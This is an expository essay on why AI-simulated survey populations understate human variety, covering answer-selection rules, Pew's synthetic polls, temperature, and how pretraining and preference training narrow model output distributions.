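$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X])+E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)].$$

The first term on the right measures how much the average answer differs from one profile to another. The second is the average variance among people who share a profile. A model that gave every persona the exact average for its profile would reproduce the first term but lose all of the second. If the profile explains 10% of the human variance, the simulated population would have only that 10%, and its standard deviation would be 32% of the human one.

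Real profiles often explain less than that. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) cites earlier work in which the facts in a persona accounted for under 10% of the variance in people's answers on many tasks. In *Probable but Not Valid*, a follow-up to their audit of simulated employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) fitted a regression that predicts Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about work from eleven facts, such as age, position and length of service. Differences between employees made up only 1.2% of the variance in its predictions. If profiles explained that share of the variance in people's answers, giving each simulated person the exact average answer for their profile would produce only 11% of the human standard deviation. The regression was fitted to just 163 people and probably missed some of what the profiles could explain, but tripling the share explained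 would raise the figure only to 19%.

### How a majority becomes unanimous

A survey usually offers fixed options, so a model can't answer "60% in favour". If it picks the most likely option instead, variety is lost in a different way. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of A and 40% of B support a policy.

| Population | Support in A | Support in B | Total variance | Share of variance between the groups | Chance of matching a given person |
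|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 0.25 | 4% | – |
| Likeliest answer for each persona | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 100% | 60% |
| Random draw for each persona | 60% | 40% | 0.25 | 4% | 52% |

Giving each person the most likely answer removes the dissenters from both groups and widens the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 100. Anyone looking at the result would conclude that group membership determines people's views on the policy. The previous section described models that exaggerate the differences between groups, but here the model exaggerates them even though its estimates for both groups are correct.

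The total variance remains in this example only because the majorities in the two groups disagree. If 55% of group B supported the policy, every persona in both groups would support it, and the variance would fall from 0.24 to zero.

The last column of the table explains why developers might end up with such a population without intending to. If a simulated member of group A supports the policy with probability $q$, the chance of matching a randomly chosen real member is

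$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q=1$. A researcher who chooses the prompt or model that predicts the most individual answers correctly will therefore favour unanimous groups. Drawing answers at random in the right proportions restores the disagreement but gets fewer individuals right.

On a rating scale, the result also depends on whether a model gives the average or the most likely answer. Suppose that, among people with a certain profile, 10% think a phrase describes a politician very well, 20% fairly well, 25% not too well and 45% not at all well. The average, rounded to the nearest option, is "not too well", while the most likely answer is "not at all well". Both rules give everyone with this profile the same answer, but the first puts them near the middle of the scale and the second puts them at the end.

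### A synthetic version of Pew's panel

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published a comparison of three waves of its own surveys with synthetic polls, whose respondents were digital twins of the Americans on its panel. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the synthetic polls estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. The earlier example of trouble falling asleep comes from this study, and the loss of variety was not limited to that example.

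| Share of questions on which an answer option attracted | Human polls | Synthetic polls |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0% | 47% |
| fewer than 1% of respondents | 1% | 66% |
| fewer than 5% of respondents | 27% | 77% |

Predicting each person's likeliest answer would produce a pattern like this. An answer that 5% of people give is seldom the most common one for any profile, so it disappears even if the model predicts its frequency correctly. The same reasoning applies to "not sure". Pew Research Center found that, on opinion questions offering this option, people chose it 16% of the time and the twins 4%. This happened even though the prompt said it was realistic for people not to know about some topics.

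Popular answers became correspondingly more common. Pew Research Center reports that 42% of Americans think China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, while 24% think both gain equally, 19% are unsure and 10% think the United States gains more. In the synthetic poll, 98% said China gains more. Every twin said that China's global influence had been growing in recent years, compared with 62% of people. Smith (2026) also reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups, as the likeliest-answer rule does with groups A and B.

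The 13 questions that tested factual knowledge fit this explanation only partly. People answered correctly about half the time and the twins about 80% of the time. On six questions where between 52% and 71% of people were right, at least 98% of the twins were. Giving each twin the likeliest answer could produce this result, because it turns a majority into near-unanimity. But it doesn't easily explain why 56% of the twins answered that European NATO members had increased their defence spending, when only 34% of people knew this. Twins that didn't give the right answer nearly always chose "not sure", whereas people who don't know the answer sometimes believe a wrong one. The model probably used its own knowledge when answering for people who lack it.

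Pew Research Center also gave its January 2026 questionnaire to two models, each answering as the same 6,700 panel members. The average error was 11.4 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Although their average errors were similar, the models produced different populations. Pew found that GPT-5.1 tended to favour the ends of scales and Opus 4.6 the middle. Abortion is a good example of this difference because the averages look so close.

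| Abortion should be | US adults (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| legal in all cases | 23 | 13 | 16 |
| legal in most cases | 37 | 49 | 32 |
| illegal in most cases | 28 | 37 | 49 |
| illegal in all cases | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Average, coded 1 to 4 | 2.27 | 2.24 | 2.41 |
| Variance, relative to people | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The last two rows are calculated from Pew's percentages, rescaled to add up to 100. Opus 4.6 almost matched the human average, but with half the human variance. It gave no one the view that abortion should be illegal in all cases, which 11% of Americans hold. GPT-5.1 kept more of the variance, but its average was further from the human one.

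Opus 4.6 may have tended to give something like an average answer, and GPT-5.1 the likeliest one. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 65% strongly approved of him and 19% approved less strongly. GPT-5.1 put 88% in the first category and 9% in the second, as expected if it overrepresented the most common answer. Opus 4.6 put 46% in the first and 53% in the second. Pew didn't test this explanation, and a test would require the probabilities each model assigned to the options.

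The likeliest-answer rule can't account for all of these errors. In the human poll, 74% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents had a favourable view of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, but 63% of their GPT-5.1 twins had an unfavourable one. If GPT-5.1 had estimated opinion correctly for each profile and always given the likeliest answer, at most half of the people represented by that 63% would have a favourable view. Even if everyone else in the group liked Kennedy, at most 69% of the whole group would, which is less than the 74% in the poll. So at least some of the model's estimates for Republicans must have been wrong.

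A correct total doesn't prove that a model has reproduced the disagreement within each group. In the simulation of Americans, 70% of Opus 4.6 twins were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 69% of people in the human poll and all of the GPT-5.1 twins. The Opus figure could come from realistic disagreement within each group, or from some groups being entirely dissatisfied and others entirely satisfied. The total support of 50% in the example with groups A and B is also exactly right.

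One study gives little reason to expect newer models to do better, but Pew notes that they may. In that study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored language models on how closely the models' simulated employees matched real ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had a median score of 0.641, compared with 0.701 for 36 older ones. The newer models showed no improvement, though their lower score could be due to chance.

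### Accurate averages and inaccurate people

Early studies of simulated respondents suggest that a model can do well on aggregates and badly on variation. Argyle and colleagues showed in *Out of One, Many* (2023) that a model given people's demographic details could reproduce aggregate patterns in American political surveys, a result they called a "silicon sample" (recounted in Chen, Zhu and Zheng, *When Synthetic Users Fail*, 2026). Bisbee and colleagues replied in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that generated answers can misrepresent how much a population and its subgroups vary.

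Ahn and colleagues tested this on four public datasets, including Argyle's. They split each human answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it, then did the same with the model's answers. The fourth column of the table gives the squared correlation between the human and the simulated deviations, which shows how well the model predicted who would answer higher or lower than average. The last two columns compare the model's accuracy, on a scale where 100 is perfect, with that of a baseline that gives everybody the average of other people's answers to the question.

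| Dataset | Model | Median standard deviation (people = 1) | Deviations predicted | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (digital twins in new studies) | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 (digital twins, survey questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | Socrates, a fine-tuned Qwen model | 0.49 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |
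| ANES (2016 US election survey) | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |

The baseline gives everyone the average answer to each question, so it has no variety within a question, but it was more accurate than the model in every dataset. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a simulated population contains distinct individuals. On Twin-2K-500, the baseline reached 92.6% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers, and the model reached 89.0%. The 85% that Park and colleagues reported for their interview-based twins is the same kind of ratio, so it is hard to interpret without the baseline's score. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour simulated people and found that only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported this baseline.

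Some of the missing spread comes from the temperature setting. Ahn and colleagues ran Socrates at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most likely response, so that random variation wouldn't hide any ability to predict individuals. The original study used 0.6. The ratio of 0.49, the lowest in the table, is therefore partly a result of this setting. The GPT-4.1 figure also comes from temperature zero. The nearly perfect 0.99 for GPT-3 is based on only four questions, and GPT-3 was still less accurate than the average answer.

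The model's answers differed from the human ones in shape as well as spread. Ahn and colleagues compressed the human answers in the Megastudy to the same average and spread as the model's. Across questions, the skewness (lopsidedness) of the compressed answers still correlated at 0.75 with that of the original human answers, compared with only 0.40 for the model's answers. Stretching the model's answers to the human spread would therefore leave them with the wrong shape.

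People's inconsistency explains only a minority of the failure to predict their answers. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variance in their deviations, 61% was stable and 39% was noise. A general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6 of the 61 percentage points. The other 55 came from stable reactions to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but dislikes cilantro. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer recovered 58%.

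The personas contained more information than the model used. A regression on the same records, which could also learn from other participants' answers to each question, predicted 15% of the variance in the deviations. If its predictions were accurate averages, the law of total variance implies that their standard deviation would be about 0.39 times the human one. GPT-4.1-mini's was typically 0.58 times the human one, so its answers varied more than the regression's predictions would, yet predicted people less well. A lot of the model's remaining variety must have had little to do with the individuals it was imitating.

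Training on human answers widened the spread but did not fix this problem. In the Megastudy, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on participants' earlier answers reached 93% of the human standard deviation, up from 63%. But its recovery of question-specific differences fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance, and the gap between its average answers and the human averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

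In the noodle study by Moon and colleagues, a model can match the human averages well but the distribution of human answers poorly. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small Alibaba model, came closest to the human averages for the number of packets bought, with a mean error of 0.73 packets, but its Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 1.81 packets. The error in the average can account for at most 0.73 of that distance, so more than one packet of it must come from the wrong shape or spread. If everyone bought the average number for the promotion, the error in the mean would be zero, but the distance would be 2.67 packets.

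The figures for some other models support a weaker conclusion than Moon and colleagues draw. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was off by 1.43 packets, which could account for nearly all of its distance of 1.47. For two models, the printed distance is smaller than the error in the average (1.67 against 2.10 for Llama-3.2-11B). This is impossible if both numbers describe the same answers, so at least one must be wrong or come from a different calculation. The results also show larger distances for two models than for the population of average buyers, although Moon and colleagues write that all the models did better than that population.

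Brand choice is a purer example of the harm done by giving the likeliest answer. One baseline always names the brand that most people preferred under the given promotion, yet its divergence from the human answers is 0.216, almost three times that of the pooled human answers, which ignore the promotion.

The best language models may have done well on brand partly because the prompt listed each respondent's own preferences, for example 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third. When a profile is this informative about the answer, choosing the likeliest answer removes little variation. For the number of packets, the prompt had only looser clues, such as how many the person usually bought in a week.

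### Asking for percentages instead of an answer

If a model has accurate beliefs about a population and loses the variety only because it gives a single answer, asking it for probabilities should recover that variety. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods by giving four models a person's demographic details and asking them either to choose an answer or to give a probability for every option. The questions came from the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes in the United States, and from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The figures are Jensen-Shannon divergences from the human answers, so lower figures mean a closer match.

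| Survey | One answer | Probability for every option |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.056–0.090 | 0.011–0.023 |
| World Values Survey | 0.23–0.38 | 0.037–0.046 |

The second range for the World Values Survey leaves out Llama-3.1-8B, which gave unusable output 85% of the time. For the other models, asking for percentages removed most of the difference between the simulated and real populations. The same models could therefore produce much of the variety missing from a single-answer poll.

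The percentages did not help predict individuals' answers. On the American questions, the best models only matched a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table. Scoring the full set of probabilities gave the same result, with the models assigning less probability to people's actual answers than the table did.

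The models still gave too much weight to groups when they answered in percentages. Political views explain about 10% of the variance in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. Choosing the likeliest answer would account for some of this gap, since it raises the share from 4% to 100% for groups A and B. But on the American survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the human share by a median of 8 percentage points when it gave one answer and 10 points when it gave percentages, which suggests that its beliefs about the groups were also exaggerated.

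Such errors could mislead a company or campaign looking for the group most favourable to an idea. Chen and colleagues calculated that the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. The models also picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. A realistic total for the whole population would not reveal either mistake.

### What temperature and random draws can recover

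A researcher who needs individual respondents can sample each answer at random from the model's probabilities. If the model gives each member of group A a 60% probability of supporting the policy, sampling at temperature 1 produces a group in which about 60% support it. The share rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 55% at temperature 2. Low temperatures therefore contribute to the loss of variety, and temperature 1 prevents it if the model's probabilities are correct.

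The model's probabilities often don't match the share of people who hold each view. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, but the model gives each member a 99% chance of supporting it. Lowering the model's figure to 60% would take a temperature of about 11. If the model is just as confident about another question, on which 80% of people agree, the right temperature is 3.3. No single setting corrects both answers, and such high temperatures would turn a written reply into gibberish. Temperature also never changes the order of the options. If the model gives the minority answer a higher probability, raising the temperature can bring both options closer to 50% but can't put the majority answer ahead.

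Moon and colleagues sampled answers from their open models at temperature 1, five times for each respondent and promotion, but the results for the number of packets were still poor.

To measure this narrowness directly, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked each of 31 text-generating models to answer 20 times as each of 30 employees from their earlier audit. The repeated answers to a question had a median entropy of 0.32 nats, while the answers of other employees had 1.36. Entropy measures how evenly answers spread over the options, and these values correspond to about 1.4 and 3.9 equally common answers. Many of the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens their probabilities, but this would lower the entropy of a typical five-option human distribution by less than a tenth, so most of the narrowness must be in the models' probabilities before sharpening.

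Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. This let them turn the same predictions into answers in three ways, by rounding the average, taking the likeliest point or drawing a point at random according to the probabilities. They scored how well the answers to each question, and the pattern of correlations between questions, matched the human data. A score of 1 is perfect on both measures.

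| Source | Answers: average | Answers: likeliest | Answers: random | Correlations: average | Correlations: likeliest | Correlations: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Liquid d1 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Random draws improved the match on individual questions for all 14 models and worsened the correlations for all 14. The reason is a counterpart to the law of total variance. For the answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ to two questions,

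$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\operatorname{Cov}(E[Y_1\mid X],E[Y_2\mid X])+E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2\mid X)].$$

The second term covers everything that links a person's answers but is missing from the profile. An employee who loves her job will probably say that she feels energetic at work and is proud of it, while a colleague with the same age, position and sector may say neither. If software draws the two answers separately, this term is zero. Each question then has a realistic mix of answers, but a simulated employee may be enthusiastic on one question and indifferent on the next.

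A text-generating model that fills in the whole questionnaire at once can make each answer depend on the earlier ones. The employees these models simulated were too consistent. The average correlation between answers to two questions was 0.36 for the median model, compared with 0.22 for people.

Random draws also can't supply information about a particular person. No decision model's probabilities predicted individual employees' answers as well as the frequencies of other employees' answers did. For all 31 text-generating models, the pooled answers from all the personas predicted an employee's answers better than the 20 answers from that employee's own persona did.

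## What training contributes

If a model's own probabilities are too narrow, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results suggest, the remedy depends on which phase of training caused this. If post-training removes variety that the base model had, researchers could return to the base model, or developers could change the post-training. If the variety was never in the pretraining text, someone has to collect new data from people.

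### Who writes the text

The pretraining objective does not favour unanimous answers. For each token, the penalty is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a question appears many times in the training text and 60% of the answers there are yes. If the model predicts yes with probability $q$, the average penalty is

$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q),$$

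which is lowest at $q=0.6$. Predicting 0.9 instead raises the penalty from 0.67 to 0.98. Pretraining therefore penalises the unanimity that choosing models by their individual accuracy encourages.

However, a base model learns how common each answer is in text, not among people. If 60% of people would answer yes and they write about the subject twice as often as the others, 75% of the answers in the text are yes, and a perfectly trained base model would give yes a probability of 75%. People who never write about the subject aren't counted at all. Anthis and colleagues add that internet text records what people say online, which can differ from what they do elsewhere.

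They also cite early work by Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and two later studies as evidence that models overrepresent the opinions of wealthy, young and politically liberal people in Western countries. Such people may write more of the text on the internet. But the people who write and rate answers in post-training are not a random sample of humanity either, so skewed opinions in a finished model don't show which phase of training produced them.

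Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. This stage uses the same loss function as pretraining, so in principle it also reproduces the variety of its data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. Output varied too little or too much depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning could move the variety towards the target from either side. But if all the examples come from a few writers with similar views, the model will learn those views.

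### How rewards sharpen a distribution

The next stage uses comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers fit a reward $r$ to these choices so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A reward difference of 1 therefore means that raters choose A about 73% of the time. Training then raises the model's average reward, but with a charge for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before this stage. The trained model $\pi$ should maximise

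$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the reference, and $\beta$ sets its price. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

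$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The remaining sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum, and for any two answers it satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, A's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A's odds of 1.5 are multiplied by $e^2\approx 7.4$, so the probabilities become about 92% and 8%. The variance falls to 32% of its original value. With $\beta=1$ the probabilities would be about 80% and 20%, and with $\beta=0.1$ B's probability would be almost zero.

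Raters don't need to agree for this to happen. If 60% of them hold answer A, the same share as in the text, and each rater prefers the answer they hold, the reward difference is $\log 1.5$, about 0.41. With $\beta=0.5$, the model's odds of answering A rise from 1.5 to $1.5^3$, a split of 77 to 23. With $\beta=0.1$, the split would be 99 to 1. More raters would not help, because the reward already represents their division correctly.

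Reward training doesn't always narrow a distribution. If A and B have equal rewards, the split stays at 60 to 40. If the reward favours the rarer answer by 1, with $\beta=0.5$, the split becomes 17 to 83. Anthis and colleagues describe a case where training could add variety that doesn't exist in the real population. About 90% of Fortune 500 executives were men in 2024, but a model whose developers have tried to remove stereotypes may assume equal numbers of men and women. With $\beta=0.5$, a reward difference of 1.1 favouring the rarer answer turns a 90 to 10 split into an even one, which nearly triples the variance.

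Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a model trained to please users may treat a persona such as "a 40-year old Hispanic man" as a clue to what the user would like to read. The safest guess is then whatever the most typical member of that group would like.

### The preference for familiar text

Even when no answer is better than another, raters may favour the one that sounds more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias (this Zhang is not the one behind CVABench). They base it on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. To represent it, they split the reward into the true quality of an answer and a bonus for being probable under the base model:

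$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

With this reward, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. It has the same effect as sampling from the base model at a temperature of $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$, but training has built this low temperature into the model, so sampling the trained model at temperature 1 won't undo it.

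*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated a model's answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, both far too large to be due to chance. With $\alpha=0.57$, a 60 to 40 split between equally good answers would become 70 to 30 if $\beta=0.5$, and 94 to 6 if $\beta=0.1$.

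These estimates are good evidence that the bias exists but weak evidence of its strength. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more probable one may be better written. The units also don't match, because the estimate uses the log-likelihood per token and the formula for the optimum uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If "per token" means the average over an answer's tokens, then with $\beta=0.5$ the exponent would be about 1.006 for a 200-token answer, compared with 2.14 for a one-token answer. Typicality bias would then hardly sharpen the choice between long texts. It could still matter for one-word survey answers, but the raters were judging an assistant's replies, and nobody knows whether they would show the same bias towards a survey answer such as "agree".

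*Verbalized Sampling* calls the bias a fundamental cause of lost diversity. Measuring the size of its effect would require training the same model on two sets of preferences, one with the bias and one without, and comparing the variety of the two models' outputs.

### Colours, birds and politicians

Reward training could have the effects derived above, and comparisons between trained models suggest how large those effects are in practice. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared populations simulated by models with and without preference training. In one task, 150 simulated participants named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and each answered twice. Murthy and colleagues then measured the distance between each participant's two answers and the distance between different participants' answers.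 If the second distance is larger, the participants differ from one another in a stable way. The human score for this difference was 15.8, and no model scored close to that.

In the regression, preference training lowered the score by 0.495. If that coefficient is in the same units as the score, the drop is only 3% of the human value, so the models would have lacked most of the human diversity about colours even without preference training.

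The other task asked which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference training lowered it by 0.079, again a real but modest effect. The simulated populations mostly had lower probabilities than people did, and they generally didn't disagree more about politicians than about animals.

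The study provides little evidence about base models. Llama 2 was the only one included, and it gave so many unusable answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both sets of results. The results therefore mainly compare models that had supervised fine-tuning with models that also had preference training. Most pairs share a base model but went through different fine-tuning, so they differ in more than preference training. Openchat and Starling allow a more controlled comparison, because Starling is Openchat after one more round of preference training, but Openchat had already been through reinforcement learning. All the models are small, with 7 billion parameters.

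A high diversity score on the colour task can come from simulated participants who differ only in the irrelevant text at the start of their prompts. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question raised the models' scores more than a persona did. Each participant gave both answers after the same text, so the measure counted any effect of that text as a stable difference between individuals.

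### Questions on which people agree or disagree

Hu and colleagues made a more direct comparison with SimBench. They tested 13 base models and their post-trained versions on how well each predicted the percentage of people choosing each option. Predicting equal percentages for all options would score 0. Overall, post-training helped the larger models, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 13.3 to 27.6. Some smaller models got worse, and OLMo-2-7B fell to −21.4.

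The benefit of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means all options are equally popular. On the questions with the most agreement, post-training improved the score by up to 40 points. The improvement shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. Above that, post-training lowered the score. The correlation between entropy and improvement was −0.942, but this is for averages over groups of questions, and individual questions follow the pattern much less closely.

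One would expect this if post-training made models too confident, but also if base models were merely vague. A program that gave every option the same percentage, whatever the question, would predict perfectly where people are evenly split and very badly where 95% of them agree. Compared with any better-informed model, it would seem especially good at questions on which people disagree. The best base model in SimBench scored 15.9, so the base models were not far from such a program. To show that base models know where people disagree, one would need to compare them with that program on the divisive questions alone.

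Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly from the next token but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages. This was reasonable because post-trained models predicted much better in writing, but it means that comparing the two versions of a model also compares two methods. Written percentages also hide any narrowing that comes from single answers, so SimBench may underestimate the loss in an ordinary simulated population.

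Hu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to divide the effect of post-training into two parts. They attribute a loss of 1.74 points to the lower entropy of the models' predictions and a gain of 6.46 points to everything else, probably in large part a better grasp of the instructions. If these figures are right, the loss from reduced variety is about a quarter of the gain. The analysis assumes that nothing else affects both entropy and accuracy, but the switch from token probabilities to written percentages plausibly affects both.

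They attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. In their account, pretraining makes a model cover everything in its data, while reward training makes it concentrate on a single highly rewarded answer. The derivation above doesn't support the claim about reward training. The optimum $\pi^*$ keeps some probability on every answer the reference model could give, and the rewards and $\beta$ determine how narrow it is. The direction of the divergence matters only when the model can't reach $\pi^*$, for example because training stops early or explores too few answers.

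Another result in SimBench suggests that training after pretraining need not reduce variety. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on psychology experiments, also improved on its base model while preserving the spread of answers on divisive questions.

The post-trained models did especially badly on questionnaires about Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies, where even the best of them often did worse than assigning equal percentages to every answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that alignment suppresses such views. That is plausible, because a helpful assistant is supposed to be neither manipulative nor paranoid. But this breakdown covers five post-trained models and none of their base versions, so the poor results could equally be because people rarely admit to such traits in writing.

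### Similar answers from different companies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report that different models are strikingly similar, so using models from several companies may recover little variety, even if the companies' data and raters differ. They collected 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, they put 100 of these to some 70 models, 50 times each. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies often used the same images and phrases. In one example, described by the technology news site The Decoder, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

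That example is more extreme than most. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) counted the ideas in answers on 12 topics. When the topic was time, the most common idea made up 68% of the answers, the second-highest share of the 12. For nature it made up 23%, and the answers were as varied as if they had used 4.9 ideas equally often. The median share across the topics was about 33%, so the answers were still fairly repetitive.

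The reassessment also questions how the original study measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 0.7 as the threshold for similarity. On about half of the prompts, answers with different ideas had an average similarity above 0.7, presumably because they share a subject and a format. Two metaphors about time will score as similar even if one is about a river and the other about a thief. So the threshold exaggerates the sameness, although counting ideas shows that some of it is real.

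Models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text, but the companies also use similar post-training methods and sometimes train on one another's outputs, so the similarity between their models doesn't show what causes it. The study's requests contained no personas, so its results can't show that a simulated pensioner and a simulated student would choose the same metaphor.

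Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each example. Reward models matched these judgements less well for answers on which raters' tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A reward is a single number for each answer, so it can't show that some people love the answer and others dislike it. Training on that number leads every persona towards the same compromise.

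### The assistant behind the persona

Post-training teaches a model to be one character, the helpful assistant. If some of that character remains when the model plays someone else, its personas will have that much in common. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the model's hidden states for each role to get a point in a "persona space", then looked for the directions in which the points differ most.

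In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the professional end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis. Traits near the assistant's end include calmness, methodicalness and conscientiousness, while bitterness and flippancy are far from it.

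Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to this assistant character, such as lawyer and researcher, because the models tended to keep their identity as an AI while playing them. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers shifted its hidden states away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In a survey of simulated lawyers, the answers may therefore partly be the assistant's. Shifting the models much further made them theatrical or mystical, which would not improve a survey.

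Pretraining seems to supply much of the character. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the texts that the post-trained version had written in its roles, and found almost the same main directions. Sharing the texts makes such agreement more likely, so they also tested how the axis affects what base models write, by adding it to the hidden states of two base models and having them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings, and the self-descriptions became more agreeable. Post-training appears to select a kind of person that the base model had already learned from its text and make that person the default.

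In Schwartz's terms, a population with this default would probably score too high on Benevolence and too low on Tradition. This is a guess, because Lu and colleagues did not measure values or compare simulated people with real ones. They conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved the models well away from it, and the latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well. The pull toward the assistant may therefore be weak in a simulation with vivid personas and strong in one that gives the model only a line of demographics and a dry question. One could test this by shifting a model along the axis while it plays a population and measuring how much the simulated people vary at each step.

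### Whether post-training narrows values

There is less evidence about values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks models' stances across the stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning moved models towards the values in its example answers, and this profile largely survived the later stages. Preference training on widely used datasets changed it very little, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express similar values. The formula for the optimum predicts this, because answers with equal rewards keep their original odds. Preference training did override the earlier profile when it used artificial data with a wider gap in values between the answers.

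For values, then, the choice of example answers may matter more than the raters' preferences. But a model's stances can become less varied even if its profile stays stable. If a model supports a position 30% of the time, stays neutral 40% and opposes it 30%, and training changes these figures to 10%, 80% and 10%, the average stance is the same but the variance has fallen by two thirds. *Value Drifts* finds that preference training mainly reinforces existing tendencies, which is also what we would see if training had narrowed the distribution. These stances are also the model's own, and a model with a firm opinion on immigration could still play people who disagree about it.

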